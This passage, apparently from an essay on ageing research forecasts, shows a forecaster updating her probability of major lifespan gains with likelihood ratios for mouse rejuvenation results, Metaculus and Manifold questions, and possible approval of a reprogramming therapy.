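The largest difference concerns repairs in animals, so the most useful result would come from mice. The middle forecaster gives robust mouse rejuvenation by 2035 a 20 percent chance and a likelihood ratio of 3, which is between the ratios implied by the optimist's and sceptic's earlier answers. Success would raise her probability from 16 to 36 percent, and failure should lower it to 11 percent. De Grey's second mouse study aims for a smaller gain of 12 months and could have results around 2028. Reaching that target might justify a ratio of 2, which would raise her probability from 16 to 27 percent.

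In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 17 percent chance that before 2032 an approved treatment will reverse people's biological age by at least ten years. She accepts that figure but uses a ratio of only 1.5, because readings on ageing clocks can improve without anyone living longer. A yes would raise her probability to 22 percent, and a no would lower it to 14 percent.

Approval of a partial reprogramming therapy for Alzheimer's disease before 2035 would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the method can work in the brain as well as the eye. She gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise her estimate to 27 percent. The site's forecasters put the chance of approval at 33 percent in February 2025. She puts it at about 5 percent, because human testing has only just begun, with the safety trial of ER-100 in the eye. She already considers approval by 2035 unlikely,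 so its absence would lower her estimate by less than one percentage point.

She should react much less if Manifold's question *By 2030, will any treatment be shown to increase human lifespan* resolves yes, which bettors gave a 36 percent chance. A randomised trial in which a widely usable drug cut death rates by a fifth would be enough. Given how fast the risk of death rises with age, that cut would add a little over two years of life.
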